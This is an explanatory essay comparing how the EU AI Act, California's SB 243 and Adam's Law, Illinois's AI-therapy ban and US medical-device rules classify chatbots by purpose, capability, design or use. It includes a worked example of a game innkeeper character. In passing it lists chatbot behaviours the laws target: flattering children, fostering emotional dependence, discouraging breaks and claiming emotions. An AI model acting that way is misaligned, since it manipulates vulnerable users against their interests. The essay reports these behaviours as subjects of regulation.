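The European Union regulates AI systems mostly by their purpose, so software for selecting job applicants must meet strict requirements, while an AI chess coach has almost none. California's companion chatbot law instead applies to chatbots mainly based on what they can do. The choice between these approaches matters most when people use a product for something its operator never offered.

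### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, divides operators into providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quotes the definition of a system's intended purpose: "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". Authorities determine this purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, other statements and technical documentation.

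A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if the Act's Annex III lists its purpose. In education, the annex covers software that decides on admissions, assesses what pupils have learned, places them at a level or monitors tests for cheating. In employment, it covers software for choosing applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring performance. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and let a person oversee the system.

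This list includes AI interviewers that evaluate applicants, but not practice interviewers that candidates use at home. That distinction is reasonable because a practice interviewer's mistakes usually harm the candidate much less.

The list covers other harms less well. A tutor that marks pupils' work and chooses their next lesson accordingly probably belongs on it. GPT Base from the Turkish trial set pupils back, but it probably doesn't belong on the list because it only answered questions. Companionship and entertainment aren't on the list. In education and employment, the Act mainly covers systems that help decide what happens to a person, which is close to "evaluate" among the eight purposes.

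The Act also bans some practices outright. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this ban as covering emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from written text. An employer whose AI interviewer scored applicants' nervousness from their voices would probably break the ban, but a candidate could use the same AI at home to practise for interviews.

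### When a business changes the purpose

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a business that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This could happen if a shop manager uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, the original provider is then no longer responsible for that system. It must still give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

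Responsibility is less clear when the original provider never set a narrow purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the customer defines the purpose of a multi-purpose tool such as ChatGPT by choosing how to use it. On that view, the shop manager takes on the provider's duties.

The European Commission's draft guidelines support the opposite view. Under them, if a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's purpose includes those uses, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The manager might therefore not have changed the assistant's purpose, because it included ranking applicants all along. The Commission seems not to have finalised the guidelines yet, and they would not be binding even in final form. The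 EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

Article 25 has little effect on private use. The Act does not count people who use a system for personal, non-professional activities as deployers, so a pupil who starts confiding in a homework helper takes on no duties. That is sensible, but the operator doesn't gain high-risk duties either, because the Act does not list confiding as a high-risk use.

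### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Several of the Act's rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work and in schools |
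| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including education and employment (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

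AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the postponement does not affect the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI.

The high-risk duties will therefore not apply to many AI interviewers in Europe for another year. For some, the wait may be much longer, because the Act exempts systems already on the market by the start date until their design changes significantly. A private employer could keep using a largely unchanged interviewer that went on sale in November 2027 without taking on these duties. Language-model products change often, so the exemption may not last long.

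### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike replies, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that a chatbot can meet this definition whatever its purpose, unless an exemption applies.

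Purpose comes back in through the exemptions, which cover:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical help, or productivity and analysis related to source information
- video game characters that can only talk about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants, such as smart speakers, that don't sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke an emotional response

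Operators of all other companion chatbots must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. They may let the chatbot talk to users only if they have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users to crisis services. They must publish details of this procedure and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

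Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. There seem to have been no public enforcement actions under the law in 2026. This is weak evidence that operators comply, since their first annual reports on crisis referrals aren't due until after July 2027.

### Adam's Law

California has already replaced part of SB 243. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, presumably after Adam Raine. The new law keeps the definition of a companion chatbot but changes how operators must treat children. The lawyers Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that operators will have to determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Under SB 243, an operator that didn't know a user's age could avoid the duties towards minors.

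From 1 July 2027, the default settings for children must turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. They must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these defaults, though children of 16 and over may return to a saved conversation. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from:

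- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in a child
- flattering a child excessively
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging a child from taking breaks

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. The largest operators will also need independent audits. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and these probably include most makers of dedicated companion apps.

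Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors on 1 January 2027, but most of its new rules start in July, so children may have less protection for six months.

### Therapy in Illinois and medical devices

Illinois strictly regulates the use of AI for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals, so companies may not offer or advertise therapy by AI. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as paperwork, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy.

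This would probably prohibit a service like Therabot, even if clinicians read its replies, because it talks to patients directly. A general-purpose assistant that never claims to offer therapy can still operate, although many people confide in one. The law may therefore lead patients to use an unsupervised chatbot instead of a supervised one with trial evidence.

US law on medical devices also depends on purpose. Software can count as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and it may then need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt. An app marketed as a way to unwind after work is probably not a device, but it could become one if its maker advertised it as a treatment for panic disorder.

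The FDA can infer the maker's intention from a product's advertising, design and distribution, so adding a disclaimer or calling the product a game is not enough to exempt it from regulation as a medical device. In 2020 the FDA authorised EndeavorRx, a video game for improving attention in children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

Adam's Law, a new California law, relies on this federal rule. It allows a companion chatbot to try to diagnose or treat a child only if its operator designed it for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device.

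### An innkeeper who remembers the player

A fantasy game might have an innkeeper called Marta, who runs on a language model. A 15-year-old player tells her he failed an exam. Marta comforts him and, when he comes back the next evening, asks whether he has talked to his teacher. The studio sells the game as entertainment and knows the player's age.

| Law | Does it cover Marta? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
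| EU AI Act | Yes, but not as a high-risk system | Tell players that she is AI, unless this is obvious |
| SB 243 | Yes, because she talks about life outside the game | Have and publish a suicide procedure, warn that she may not suit some minors, and give this player an AI notice and break reminders |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Yes, if children may use her | Turn off her memory by default, limit chatting time, and assess risks to children |
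| Illinois's therapy law | Probably not | None, as long as the studio doesn't offer her as therapy |
| US medical device law | Probably not | None, as long as the studio doesn't intend her to treat an illness |

Marta has the same conversation with the boy in every row, but the legal duties range from none to a redesign. With her memory off, she would no longer remember the exam, and remembering such things was the point of the character. Adam's Law also makes no explicit exception for fiction. If Marta says she worried about the boy all night, she is claiming an emotion, even if every player understands that an innkeeper in a story would talk that way.

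Small changes to the product would change which laws apply. If Marta judged players' moods from their voices, the EU would probably treat her as an emotion recognition system, which is on the high-risk list. If the studio advertised her as a treatment for depression, it could violate Illinois's law, and she could be classed as a medical device.

The studio could also try to bring Marta under SB 243's game exemption by limiting her to talk about the inn, the dragon and the price of ale. This would be difficult because the exemption requires that the character *cannot* discuss mental health or self-harm, and written instructions alone would not ensure that. The wording may even discourage a useful safeguard. If Marta stepped out of the story to ask whether a despairing player was safe, a court could decide that she had discussed self-harm and so was not exempt. It would be better to exempt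 characters that talk only about the game, except when they refer players in danger to help.

### What purpose does well

Regulating AI by its purpose lets lawmakers match duties to what is at stake. A law can reasonably require an employer to keep records and have a person oversee an AI interviewer that affects thousands of applicants, but the same requirements would burden a student who has built an interview practice tool for friends. An operator also knows before launch what it plans to sell, so it can comply before anyone is harmed.

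The weakness of these laws is that operators write the descriptions of their own systems' purposes. The journalist Bertuzzi reported in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (2025) that some makers of general-purpose systems were already excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their regulatory exposure. The Commission's draft would make such exclusions less effective when they contradict the advertising. But under the EU's rules, the provider still classifies its own system first, and an authority checks the classification later, if at all.

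Even an honest description of a product's purpose may not match how people use it, as with Character.AI and, allegedly, the search engine on the school laptop. A law could classify both products correctly by their stated purposes and still miss the conversations at issue. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that purpose is also harder to discern for general-purpose systems and for agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

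### Regulating what a system can do

A law based on capability stops operators from avoiding duties by relabeling their products. Eichen and Leong expect California's definition to cover some general-purpose assistants, and Bass, Berry & Sims expect more chatbots to meet it as the technology improves. Basing the law on capability seems right for emotional dependence, which can develop even if the operator never offered companionship.

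Such a law can cover too much. A friendly maths tutor that remembers its pupils could arguably meet the definition. Legislators may have intended something narrower, since an analysis in the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support. Adam's Law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only for education, but not secondary schools, so a pupil revising for an exam might reach the two-hour limit.

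In 2025, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter capability rule that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Almost any language model might say something harmful under enough pressure, so few operators could have been sure of complying. In his veto message, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, he asked for an approach that would not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

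Eichen and Leong report that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, whether or not the chatbot can be a companion. This makes the law simpler to apply, but adults may have to give up some privacy even to use a chatbot for recipes.

### Regulating design features

Lawmakers can also regulate the features that may cause harm, as New York's 2025 law on AI companions partly does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* compares it with California's SB 243 and notes that New York's definition refers to a system's memory of the user and its unprompted messages. Marta has both features, since she asks about the boy's teacher before he mentions the exam. If the studio removed her memory, she would probably fall outside New York's definition but could still meet California's.

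Inspectors can check features without guessing what an operator intended, and rules about features can apply to a game, a tutor or an assistant alike. Judge Conway took a similar approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* when she let claims about alleged design defects continue. Particular rules also have some experimental support. For example, the experiment on delayed goodbyes is a reason to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks.

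Other rules have less evidence to support them. Nobody seems to have tested whether a two-hour daily limit makes children less dependent or sends them to another app when they reach it. Memory can strengthen an attachment, but it also lets an AI tutor recall that a pupil struggles with fractions. A detailed list of banned features may also go out of date quickly as operators find new ways to keep people's attention.

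### Regulating actual use

For decisions about workers, it may be best to regulate what the employer does. In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 947, a bill that would stop employers from disciplining or dismissing people solely on the basis of an automated system's output. If an employer relied mainly on the output, a person would have to corroborate it. Such a rule would apply whether the employer used specialised software or a general-purpose assistant. As of mid-September, the bill was awaiting the governor's decision (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

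This approach puts the duty on whoever makes the harmful decision. It works fairly well for employers, who keep records and can change their procedures, but badly for private conversations, which the operator would have to monitor. Punishing a lonely person for using a homework helper as a friend would also be unreasonable, so the duty has to return to the operator.

The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent is based on a system's purpose, design and actual use. Under the 2026 amendments, a provider may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes them, whatever its stated purpose. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images.

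A similar rule could require operators of any chatbot to guard against foreseeable emotional dependence. It would be harder to enforce than a ban on producing certain images, which an inspector can test in an afternoon, because dependence may take months to develop and may affect only some users.
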